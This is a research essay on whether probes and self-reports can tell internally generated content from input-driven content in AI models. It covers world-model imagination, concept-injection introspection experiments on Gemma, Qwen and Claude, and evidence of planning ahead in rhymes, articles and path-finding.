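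It helps to include an intermediate condition, based on the distinction in *Biased Dreams* (2026) between one-step predictions that start from observed states and longer runs that rely on the model's own predictions.

| Condition | Image at the previous step | Image now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived scene | Yes | Yes |
| One-step prediction | Yes | No |
| Longer imagined run | No | No |

If the position probe works on one-step predictions but fails ten steps into an imagined run, accumulated error is the likely cause. If it already fails on one-step predictions, the model may be using a different format for content it hasn't seen, or it may be predicting badly. Training a second probe on the predicted scenes would help distinguish these explanations.

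Averaging can create a false difference between imagined and stimulus-driven content. In the example with the post, each imagined run puts the ball on one side, so a probe could find it there at full strength. The average over many runs has the ball at half strength on each side. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* averages 500 imagined runs from the same starting state. This is a reasonable way to estimate the model's expected outcome, but it could make imagined content look weaker than it is in any single run, as variable timing can in EEG.

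Hafner and colleagues' original results include something like cross-decoding. They gave the model the first five images of an episode, then let it predict the next 45 steps from the actions alone. The network that turns states into images had learned from states computed with images, but it also produced accurate images from the imagined states. The paper illustrates this with two held-out episodes, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement of how well decoding transfers.

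Hegde, Popov and colleagues reported a similar test of a model called LeWAM in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (October 2026). LeWAM is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the representation of the next image instead of its pixels. Each prediction can become part of the input for the next, although the model is not recurrent in Dreamer's sense. The researchers trained a separate network to turn the frozen model's representations into pictures. They gave the model three frames of a T-shaped block being pushed across a table and had it predict five more from the recorded actions.

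LeWAM's imagined frames kept the block in the right place but blurred its rotation. Two distractors that were irrelevant to the task, a moving dot and a sliding bar, almost completely disappeared. The rotation was just as blurry in the frames that the model had actually received. The distractors were also missing from its representation of real frames, at least in a form that a linear probe could recover. The probes explained 81% of the variance in the state of the block and the pusher, and none of the variance in the distractors' positions. So although people can also leave unneeded details out of a mental image, the missing distractors do not seem to be a sign of imagination here. LeWAM seems to drop them when it encodes a scene, before it generates any imagined frames.

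The same test would be more informative on a model that does represent the distractors. Hegde and colleagues found that linear probes explained 79% of the variance in the distractors' positions in a model that learned by reconstructing images. If the distractors disappeared only from that model's imagined frames, that would be a real difference between perceived and imagined scenes. The test would still be of little use for a scene that had no distractors to begin with.

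### Tracking a ball behind an occluder

Monkeys and small recurrent networks have both performed a task close to imagining the dot. A ball crosses a screen, sometimes bouncing off a wall, and spends about the last 0.9 seconds behind an occluder. The player has to meet it with a paddle on the other side. Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022), in *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, trained several hundred networks on this task, each with 10 or 20 units. Once the ball is hidden, each new network state depends only on the previous one.

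The task doesn't strictly require tracking, because the ball's initial position and velocity determine where it will end up. Networks trained only to place the paddle also learned the task. Others had to report the ball's position throughout, including while it was hidden. Across all the networks, the more accurately the ball's hidden position could be decoded, the more the network's errors resembled those of humans and monkeys.

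The networks also needed the ball's velocity to update its position. The researchers hadn't trained them to report velocity, but a linear decoder could still read it. The velocity signal became stronger once the ball was hidden, whereas Robinson and colleagues found a weaker signal for imagined dots than for seen ones. Losing the input can thus make some content easier to decode, perhaps because the network then depends more on that content.

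*Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri, 2025) reports recordings from 1,889 neurons in two monkeys. A single linear decoder tracked the ball when it was visible and when it was hidden, with no significant difference in accuracy. Decoded and true positions correlated at 0.97 horizontally and 0.83 vertically. The monkeys could move their eyes and hands freely, but the ball's position remained decodable after the researchers accounted for those movements.

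This is good evidence of a shared code, although the researchers appear to have fitted the decoder to both phases together. Training it on visible balls and then decoding hidden ones would be a harder test. Another problem is that the occluder always covered the last part of the path, so a probe trained to distinguish "visible" from "hidden" could succeed by reading how far the ball had travelled. Placing the occluder at random would remove this shortcut.

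In the monkeys, a decoder could also predict the ball's endpoint from about 250 milliseconds after the ball started moving, well before it was hidden. The networks' predictions improved only gradually. The ball's position and velocity, which were also decodable, could account for much of the early prediction in the monkeys. The monkeys' neurons therefore carried the position of a visible ball and information about a place it had not yet reached at the same time. The time of a recording would not be enough to tell which of the two was anticipated.

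### Results that would separate source

A convincing experiment on layers would vary the source of content independently of how hard the content is to compute. Some prompts could spell out the dot's position letter by letter, while others let the model infer it easily, for example from a rule that the dot never moves. If inferred positions still appeared in later layers than stated ones across many such prompts, layers would provide evidence about source. If the inferred positions appeared earlier, layers would mainly reflect difficulty.

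Token positions can't distinguish two authors who write the same text. At most, they could distinguish content already in the text from content the model anticipates. To show anticipation, a probe would have to find the dot's next position before the text named it, and fail when the dot moved at random. This would show that the content was available early, but not whether the model had generated it or the probe had computed it from the earlier positions.

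A recurrent world model allows a more direct test. A researcher could switch the camera on and off at random steps, so that imagined scenes didn't always follow perceived ones, and train a probe to tell the two apart. The probe would then have to work on new scenes, with the ball in the same positions and equally predictable in both conditions. The hardest cases would be those where the ball did exactly what the model had predicted. A probe that only detects surprising images would fail there, and so would any probe if training had made the model represent perceived and imagined scenes identically.

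## Whether signal strength separates internal content from what was shown

In EEG, imagined positions give a weaker signal than seen ones, and people seem to rely partly on strength when they judge whether something is real. An AI model that worked the same way would treat weak internal content as a thought but mistake strong internal content for something in its input. Concept injection can test this because the experimenter sets the content's strength. As Ferrara (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, psychologists can't set a particular representation inside a person's head and then ask about it.

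### What "strength" means in an injection

An injection changes the activation at chosen token positions in one layer:

h becomes h + α|h|v

Here h is the activation before the injection, |h| is its length, v is a unit vector that represents a concept, and α is the relative strength. At α = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as h. If v is at right angles to h, the cosine similarity between the new activation and v is α/√(1 + α²), or 0.10 for α = 0.1, 0.20 for α = 0.2 and 0.37 for α = 0.4.

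Gemma-3-27B's raw concept vectors grow roughly twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, and the factor |h| corrects for this growth. The table uses measurements by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues to show what would happen if a researcher simply doubled the raw vector and added it.

| Layer | Length of the activation | Length of the raw concept vector | Relative strength of the doubled vector | Multiplier needed for α = 0.2 |
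| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 16,343 | 289 | 0.04 | 11.3 |
| 29 | 47,856 | 1,242 | 0.05 | 7.7 |
| 37 | 51,617 | 4,064 | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| 41 | 51,138 | 5,784 | 0.23 | 1.8 |

With a fixed multiplier, a model might detect injections at layer 41 and miss them at layer 21 only because those at layer 41 are about six times stronger. Using relative strength removes that problem within one model, but the same value doesn't carry over to other models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, another model in the same study, needed an α about five times as large as Gemma's.

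### A thought and a sentence

Lindsey first tested whether Claude models notice injections. The prompt told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts", then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named about 20% of the injected concepts. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and strong ones sometimes led the model to describe the concept as part of its surroundings. After an injection of "dust", for example, it mentioned a faint speck of dust.

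The concept directions come from activations that text produced, so injecting "bread" might make a model misread its input as containing the word. To check, Lindsey gave the model a sentence, injected an unrelated concept at the sentence's tokens, and asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. Another model judged which of ten words the named word was closest to, so guessing would score 10%. The repeated sentence had to be an exact copy. A model passed a sentence-concept pair only if it got both tasks right. Every model did this well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 managed it when the injection was of intermediate strength and about two thirds of the way through its layers.

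An injected thought can thus be present without overwriting the text. An injection two thirds of the way up leaves activations in the lower layers unchanged, so the model can copy the sentence from there. Each question also indicates which source to report, so the test leaves out the harder task of determining whether "bread" was on the page. Lindsey found that performance dropped a lot without the words "Answer immediately" in the prompt, and treats the result only as proof that the ability exists.

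### A thought and a picture

In experiments of November 2026, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the model's own answers to tell injected content from what was shown. Each answer had the fields SEEN, INJECTED (yes or no) and THOUGHT. They tested all six vision-language models with 150 concepts that are easy to picture, and used 50 of the concepts to choose the injection layer and strength for each model. To inject a thought, they added the concept's direction at the tokens that open the model's turn and at every token it then generated, so the concept was never in the picture or the question.

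An answer counted as a clean identification only if the model reported an injection, named the right concept as the thought and did not also name it as seen. With a grey picture and injections at layer 37 of 62 (α = 0.2), Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 44.7% of trials and made a clean identification in 34.7%. On the 100 concepts not used to choose these settings, the clean rate was 33.0%.

| Control | Result in Gemma-3-27B |
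| --- | --- |
| No injection (972 trials) | Reported an injection in 0.3% |
| Random direction with the same relative strength | Never reported an injection |
| Named thought compared with an unrelated concept | Never matched |
| Same injection, but a request for the first word that comes to mind | Gave the concept word in 3.3%, compared with 31.3% in the main task |
| Unrelated factual questions with the answer "no" | Never answered "yes" |

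The request for a first word is the most useful control because it measures how strongly an injection pushes a model towards saying the concept word, whether or not the model has detected the injection. The gap between 3.3% with this control and 31.3% with the question about injected thoughts suggests that the question has an effect beyond this push. But the two prompts also invite different answers, and a model may default to a particular first word that an injection doesn't easily change, so 3.3% could understate the push.

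No other model passed this control, so the evidence that a vision-language model can name an injected thought comes from one model. Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection in 61% of trials but gave the exact concept word in only 3.3%, less often than when the researchers just asked for a word (8.7%). LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't follow the instructions for the control, so its score has no baseline.

### When the model reports a thought as something it saw

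With the grey picture, the share of trials in which Gemma named the injected concept as the object it saw rose with strength, from 0% at α = 0.1 to 22.7% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. Stronger internal content is more likely to pass for perception here, as it is under the reality threshold in people, whose judgements followed the combined signal in the fusiform gyrus.

If a threshold on strength were the whole explanation, it shouldn't matter where the content enters the network. It matters a great deal:

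| Where the direction was added | Kind of direction | α | Concept reported as seen | Injection reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer tokens, layer 37 | From text | 0.2 | 22.7% | 44.7% |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | From pictures | 0.2 | 47–49% | 0–2% |
| Vision encoder, layer 26 | From pictures | 1.0 | 43% | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | Random | 0.8 | 0% | 46% |

The vision encoder is the network that turns a picture into image tokens. Gemma could evidently report that something was wrong when a meaningless vector was added at the image tokens. When the vector represented "dog", Gemma usually reported either a dog or nothing unusual.

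The rows differ in layer, strength and kind of direction as well as position, and there are 256 image tokens but only a few tokens that open an answer. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues accept that the comparison doesn't isolate position. A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer by keeping the layer, direction and strength the same but starting the injection about 60 tokens earlier, at the question. The share of concepts reported as seen fell from 22.7% to 6.0%, while clean identification fell only from 34.7% to 28.0%. If total strength were what counted, adding the concept at more positions should have raised the share reported as seen, not lowered it.

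The wording of the prompt mattered just as much. The standard prompt includes a sentence describing an injected thought as separate from the picture. Without that sentence, clean identification fell to 10.0%, and reports of the concept as seen rose to 65%. Clean identification fell to zero when the question about the injection came before the question about the picture. It also fell to zero with an introduction adapted from Lindsey's, and the concept was then reported as seen in 52% of trials. If the instructions are moving a threshold, as may happen in people too, that threshold would be hard to use for judging where content came from, because a sentence in the prompt can move it this far.

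A visible object cut Gemma's clean identification to 2.7%, partly because Gemma then reported an injection in only 15.3% of trials instead of 44.7%. Real photographs gave almost the same result. When the injection was at layer 33, Gemma still reported it in 45% of trials but got both the object and the thought right in only 9%. LLaVA instead improved from 6.7% to 16.0% when there was an object to look at. Its descriptions of the grey picture had named the injected concept in nearly half the trials, and a visible object may have given it something better to describe.

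These pictures were all easy to see. The closest equivalent of the experiments with barely visible patterns would show the model an object so faint that it usually misses it, and inject either the same concept or a different one. If the model adds the two signals, as people seem to, the matching injection should help it detect the object. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested matching injections, but with clear pictures. Gemma reported seeing the object in 87 to 99% of these trials. With the injection at layer 37, it reported the object as both seen and thought in only about 1%.

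The confusion also occurs when the prompt doesn't mention thoughts. The researchers asked Gemma to describe each of 108 photographs in a sentence while they injected a direction for an object that wasn't in the photograph. When they injected it at the image tokens, 87% of the captions mentioned the object. When they injected it at the answer tokens, 5% did at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 0.4. But when they asked directly whether the object was in the picture, the share of "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12 and 19%, and unrelated or random directions raised it by similar amounts. Yes-or-no checks of a model's vision would miss most of these errors.

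### Stages in Gemma's layers

To find out at which layers the visible object interferes, the researchers replaced the activations at the image tokens with those from a grey picture, starting at a chosen layer. Starting the replacement at layer 5 or 15 brought clean identification back to about 33%. Starting it at layer 25 or later left clean identification below 3%, and the model reported the injected concept as seen in 69 to 77% of trials. The text positions must therefore pick up the relevant information about the picture between layers 15 and 25.

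Injections at the image tokens fit this account. They made the model report seeing objects when applied at layers 5 to 21, but not at layers 29 or 37, by which point the text positions had already taken in the information from the picture. Content added early enough at those tokens reaches the answer by the same route as content from a real picture, which probably explains why the model hardly ever flags it. Injected thoughts enter by a different route, and Gemma identified them best at layer 37.

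Reports could still change at layer 45. The researchers subtracted the average activation in trials where the model leaned towards "no" for INJECTED from the average in trials where it leaned towards "yes", and added the resulting direction at that layer. With the prompt that asked about the injection first, clean identification rose from zero to 38.7%, so Gemma had been carrying the right concept without reporting it. With the prompt adapted from Lindsey's, the same direction raised "yes" answers to 39%, but clean identification only reached 2.7%, and the model still reported the concept as seen in 49% of trials. A failure to report a thought can thus mean that the model withheld it or assigned it to the picture. With the standard prompt, the direction also caused false alarms in 83% of trials without an injection, so only the correct names count as evidence.

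### Do the models detect the thought or just a disturbance?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, doubt that models have access to what was injected. They tested 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If detection drew on the content, one would expect the wrong guesses to at least be related to the injected concept.

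They argue that the model notices something unusual and then guesses, and that it guesses correctly mostly because the injection keeps pushing it towards the word. When they stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less, at least for injections in the later layers. Correct guesses also came later than wrong ones. For injections at layer 35, they appeared about 43 words into the answer, compared with about 12.

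A model that detects only a disturbance can't tell which of its contents is internal. Gemma's clean identifications count against the strongest version of this view, if one trusts the control with the first word. But Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), who traced how Gemma-3-27B detects injections in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection and naming are largely separate. In their account, many features in the layers just after the injection respond to it, and together they suppress "gate" features in later layers that favour the answer "no". When they removed the injection's effect on the most important gates, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they also made the model begin its answer with a claim of detection, its ability to name the concept fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The most important of these gates is in layer 45, the same layer at which Khezresmaeilzadeh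 and colleagues altered Gemma's reports.

Injections may also simply make models say "yes". Lindsey found no such bias for unrelated questions, and Lederman and Mahowald found little. But when Lederman and Mahowald kept the framing of the experiment and changed only the claim, Qwen agreed in 29% of trials at one setting that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In the same layers, it claimed to detect real injections more often than it agreed with these claims. Lederman and Mahowald had earlier taken a gap between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states, but they lost confidence in this interpretation when longer prompts about the model itself produced equally low rates. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) report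 that changing the strength of an injection in small models changed the bias towards "yes" but not the models' real sensitivity to injections. A rise in reported detections with strength is therefore weak evidence without a control for this bias.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises the objection most relevant to source, which is that in the usual experiment "someone injected a thought" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. The researchers added a "gaslight" condition, in which nothing is injected but the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often labelled these trials as injections. When "manipulation of the text" was added as a possible answer, both models still failed to distinguish it from injection. Llama tended to answer "injection" and Qwen "no intervention".

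Singh and colleagues don't equate this failure with a lack of introspection, because a model might represent its own thoughts accurately without knowing where they came from. But telling internally generated content from stimulus-driven content means knowing where it came from, and the models failed at this even though the sentence about the obsession was in their prompt.

### Length or alignment

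Singh and colleagues also describe a simple rule that would pass a detection test by measuring only strength, which is to print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation exceeds some threshold. The models don't seem to follow this rule. An injection at right angles to the activation multiplies its length by √(1 + α²), so at α = 0.2 it adds only 2%, whether v means "dog" or is random. Yet Gemma detected nearly half of the concepts and none of the random directions. Macar and colleagues also ruled out the length of the concept vector as an explanation for which concepts Gemma detects.

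Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed answer in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions, or at none, and asked the model for the position. The text was identical in every case, and they scored only the first token of the answer so the model couldn't take clues from its own words. Average accuracy was 44 to 66% in three models, compared with 10% for guessing, although they selected concepts that were easy to locate. When they injected random directions of the same length instead, accuracy was below 10%.

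They then compared these concepts with others that the models located poorly, focusing on the attention heads that affect whether the model reports anything. An attention head matches a query at the current position with keys at earlier positions. The main change that an injection made to the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for the easy concepts, but the query responded to it 1.2 to 1.8 times more strongly. Whether a model reports an injection thus seems to depend more on how well the change aligns with the query than on its size. This comparison is correlational, and Zou and colleagues haven't yet altered the alignment directly.

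They also partly answer the gaslight experiment. When they wrote the concept word into the text at one of the ten positions and injected nothing, the models rarely picked that position, so they rarely mistook an odd word in the input for an injection. But one odd word is a much milder manipulation than a paragraph about an obsession. The models also had no way to answer that the text had changed, so it's unclear whether they could tell the two sources apart if asked.

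### What a probe would add

These results all rely on models' reports, which depend on training as well as on activations. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction behind Gemma's refusals, which partly come from training models to deny having thoughts, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A probe reads the activations directly, so it doesn't depend on whether the model answers.

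In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a very strong vector (α = 4) into one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. They also trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the activation just before the answer. Early in the model's pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance level. By the end, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

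The same probe scored 37.2% before the network was trained, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. A network with random weights has no thoughts to monitor, but a disturbance in one place still leaves traces in later activations. A probe that detects injections may be reading those traces, in which case its success would be little evidence about content that a model produces by itself.

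A researcher could train a probe on activations at the text positions to recognise objects in real pictures. They could then apply it to the trials in Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' experiment in which Gemma wrongly reported seeing the injected concept. If the probe detected the concept, the injected content would have taken on the form of visual content before the model answered. If it didn't, the mistake would more likely have arisen while the model was choosing its answer.

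The researcher could also train a probe to classify the source of the content, with "in the picture" and "injected" as labels. The training set would need clear, faint and partly hidden objects so that both groups covered the same range of strengths, and the test set would need new concepts. The researcher should then test the probe on content that the model generated without any injection, such as the seven that Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out internally. If the probe detected injected dogs but missed that seven, it would be detecting only injection, not internally generated content in general.

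## Whether decoded future content is generated or only recoverable from the input

Suppose a language model has written "For breakfast she peeled", and a probe applied to the activations at "peeled" predicts that the word after next will be "orange". The model may already have selected "orange", since the word in between depends on that choice ("an" before "orange", but "a" before "banana"). However, "breakfast" and "peeled" also make "orange" likely, and a probe trained on enough text could learn to predict it from activations that represent only the words so far. In that case, the prediction would come from the probe, and the model would have generated no anticipated content.

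The activations can't contain information that the text lacks, so, as Sion points out, the important questions are how the model represents and organises what the input already determines, and whether it uses the result. A researcher has to find out how much of the inference from "peeled" to "orange" the model has made and how much the probe has added.

### Preparing for later words or leaving clues

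*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this kind. It used the activations at a single token in GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, to predict the tokens two or more positions later. At some layers, these predictions matched the model's own later predictions over 48% of the time.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named two explanations for such results in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, the model computes something because later positions will need it, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help with later ones. For example, if a model represents the topic of breakfast to predict the next word, that feature also helps predict "orange" later in the text.

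Training can produce pre-caching because a prediction error at a late position also changes how the model processes earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues blocked this effect, so that training adjusted the processing of each token only to improve the prediction of the next one. A model trained this way can still leave breadcrumbs, but this "myopic" training does not reward pre-caching.

The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. A small transformer received random numbers and had to return either the current number x or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a single layer, so it helps to compute each sine when its number arrives, although the answer at that position never depends on it. Ordinary models did this and had errors of 0.003 to 0.096. Myopic models had errors of 0.97 to 1.26, compared with 1.26 for always answering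 zero. A linear probe could read the sine from the ordinary models' activations. The probe couldn't have calculated the sine from x, because x and sin(10x) are almost uncorrelated, so the model must have computed it.

On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. GPT-2 with normal training had an average surprise of 3.28, compared with 3.40 for the myopic version and 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens. So the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. But this GPT-2 had only 124 million parameters, and in a second set of models the advantage of normal training grew with size, up to the largest model, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

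Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested whether look-ahead relies on pre-caching in Gemma 2 2B. They removed features one at a time and compared the effects on the next token and on later tokens. The features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less than the others to a linear predictor of upcoming words, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. But when they trained tiny models on children's stories, the myopic models had an average surprise of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for the ordinary ones. Models therefore seem to prepare for later text, but a probe that predicts later words may be relying on other features.

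They also describe a third possibility, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position can also appear at others where it has no use. A feature with no immediate use therefore doesn't prove preparation.

### Rhymes

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end with a word that rhymes with one in the first, so a model might benefit from choosing that word early. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied this in three families of open models, but first tested how far ahead probes can predict tokens in ordinary text. They had models continue passages from a large text collection and trained linear probes to predict the token a given number of positions ahead, counting a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, it was no better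 than a baseline that used only word frequencies, at every layer of all three models tested.

In the couplets, the first line might end in "fright" and the model's second line in "night". The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but a probe at the line break predicted it far better than the eight-token probe did in ordinary text. The line-break probe also did better than probes at words in the second line, although those were closer to the rhyme. Its lead over the probe at the first word of that line grew from 11 percentage points in Gemma-3-1B to 38 in Gemma-3-27B.

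But the word "fright" is in the prompt, so the activations at the line break might carry its sound without the model ever using it from there. To test this, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position with those from a prompt whose first line ended in a word such as "fear", and counted how many second lines rhymed with the new word.

| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word's activations | New rhyme after replacing the line break's activations |
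| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In the large Qwen and Llama models, the probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but that position had almost no effect on the rhyme, which the models apparently retrieved from the first line's last word when needed. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moved to the line break around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. This comparison uses only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the others is too large for that to matter much.

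Even Gemma's result doesn't settle whether the content is generated or stimulus-driven. The replacement shows that the model uses something stored at the line break, but this could be the sound "-ight" rather than the word "night". Only the word would be anticipated content, since the sound comes from the first line and the model would just have moved it to the line break.

An earlier experiment by Lindsey and others on Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to showing an anticipated word. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the line break, features were active for "rabbit" and "habit", neither of which was in the prompt. Haiku normally ended the second line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended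 the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. They count a feature as planning if it promotes a particular later token, and if suppressing it early changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. If the later token already appears in the prompt, they answer "can't say", because the feature may be a response to the prompt. The same rule is sensible for any probe meant to tell whether content was generated internally or came from the input.

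Gemma-2-2B got the same first line and wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of its features passed the test, and those for "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote the word. A good rhyme is therefore not evidence that a model chose it in advance. The model did pass the test in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for that "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that leads to it, and suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead.

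### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of a word that the model hasn't yet written. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether three small models forecast that word. Using Wikipedia text, they fitted a linear map from the activations just before the article to the final activations at the article, which the model uses to predict the next word. In late layers, the map's top five predictions included the correct word in up to about 90% of examples. In Llama-3.3-70B, they included it in 81.8% of examples, compared with 45.1% when a randomly chosen word replaced the article.

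The 90% applies only to very predictable words. Kim and Lee kept an example only if the article was the model's first choice and the following word was its first choice given the article. The random words passed the same filter, so the filter doesn't explain the gap between the two conditions. But an article carries little information, and skipping it probably reduces the forecast's accuracy less than skipping a word like "atomic" in "atomic particles". Comparing "a" and "an" with "the" would be a better control, since "the" is just as uninformative but its spelling doesn't depend on the next word.

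Kim and Lee also intervened on the model's activations. They found the direction in the model's word vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from the rest, and used their map to translate it back to the position before the article. When they set the activations along that direction to the average for the other article, the model's choice of article changed in 84 to 90% of cases at the best layers.

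They conclude that the model forecasts the word and uses its sound to choose the article. I think another explanation is possible. Just before the article, the late layers already contain the choice between "a" and "an", which strongly indicates whether the next word starts with a vowel sound. The map may have learned to use this clue. If so, the translated direction would partly be the article choice itself, and changing it would change the article. This explanation also fits the finding that the intervention worked only in the last layers, later than the forecast appeared. A stronger test would be to swap the forecast of "orange" for that of "banana" in an earlier layer and check whether "an" becomes "a".

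A forecast of "orange" helps the model choose "an", so even myopic training could produce it. If the forecast is real, it is still internally generated content, so the distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs doesn't quite match the one between content the model generates and content that is only recoverable from the input.

A forecast also doesn't always mean that the model came up with the word. In another test, Kim and Lee had the model translate a Chinese sentence containing an invented word into English. The model's choice of article followed the sound they had built into the invented word's vector. The model chose the article before it reached the word in the translation, but the word was already in the prompt.

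### Longer horizons and unused paths

A trained probe can add information of its own, so Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided training one to predict future content. They compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes and measured the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. One code summarised the model's processing of the prompt, and the others summarised the final activations at each token it wrote afterwards.

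How far ahead the prompt code was informative depended on the task. In small models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In models trained to find a path through a network of numbered nodes, it stayed high for later steps. On short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, as if the model worked backwards from the goal.

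However, mutual information can be high even if the model computed nothing in advance. The model can attend to the prompt when it writes the fourth node, so the activations there will share information with the prompt's activations.

The researchers also built problems with two correct paths and one incorrect decoy, which shared no intermediate nodes. On problems that the normally trained model solved, the prompt code carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long. Merely storing the node numbers would not explain this difference. The result suggests that the model has worked out something about which nodes lead to the goal, though not that it considered the unused path as an alternative.

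Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to decode whole paragraphs from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the break before each paragraph. In one method, they put these activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and had it generate text. In the other, a linear map predicted a vector for the paragraph's meaning, and a separate network turned the vector into text. The table gives the average similarity between the decoded text and the paragraph the model actually wrote.

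| Information available | Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 |
| Activations, copied into a blank model | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations, read by a linear map | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break helped about as much as five tokens of the paragraph. A model that reads the preceding text does much better, so the decoded content was recoverable from the input. Pochinkov and colleagues accept that a complex enough probe could infer a plan that isn't there. Their first method has no trained probe, but the blank copy is a language model and could turn a stored topic into a plausible paragraph. The linear map matched the general subject more often, but 15% of the blank copy's paragraphs shared moderately specific details with the original, compared with 3% of the map's.

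### The route a model rejected

When a model chooses one of two routes, a probe may find the other route in its activations. Sion separates three claims one could make about this finding. The activations may contain information about the rejected route, the model may have computed that information by working through the route, and the information may have influenced the choice. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next.

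In Sion's experiments, Gemma-4-31B-it read a list of rules describing two routes through a set of labelled states, with rewards at the end, and answered with the letter of the better route. A probe used the activations just before the answer to identify a state on the rejected route. The original plan was to decode that route's last state, until an audit found that in all 300 pilot problems this state had the lowest reward in the prompt and so could be identified from the rewards alone.

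Sion then chose a state halfway along the route and fixed the analysis in advance. The problems came in pairs, and the probe had to get both right. It did so for 2.0% of 293 pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A simple program that used seven features of the text and the model's choice got 19.5% of pairs right. But later checks showed that the probe couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt named outright, so its failure revealed little about the model.

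A better probe compared the activations before the answer with those at each label in the prompt, and got 68.8% of pairs right. But only two states lay at the relevant depth, one on each route. Sion also tried a decoder that identified the state on the *chosen* route and then picked the other one, which was right for 81.8% of pairs. The probe could therefore have identified the rejected state by elimination, without decoding anything about the rejected route.

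The repaired test gave the rejected route two possible continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The second problem in each pair swapped these outcomes. The model's choice stayed the same, and the activations at the two labels were bit-for-bit identical because the labels came before the changed rules in the input. A decoder that used only the choice and the labels would give the same answer to both problems and could get only one right. To do better than 50%, the probe had to detect a difference in the activations that preceded the answer.

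The probe was right in 52.1% of cases (p = 0.18), meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 18% of the time. Sion had already checked that the probe could detect other things. It picked out a state on the chosen route from twelve candidates with 88.6% accuracy, and the chosen route's continuation with 75.6%.

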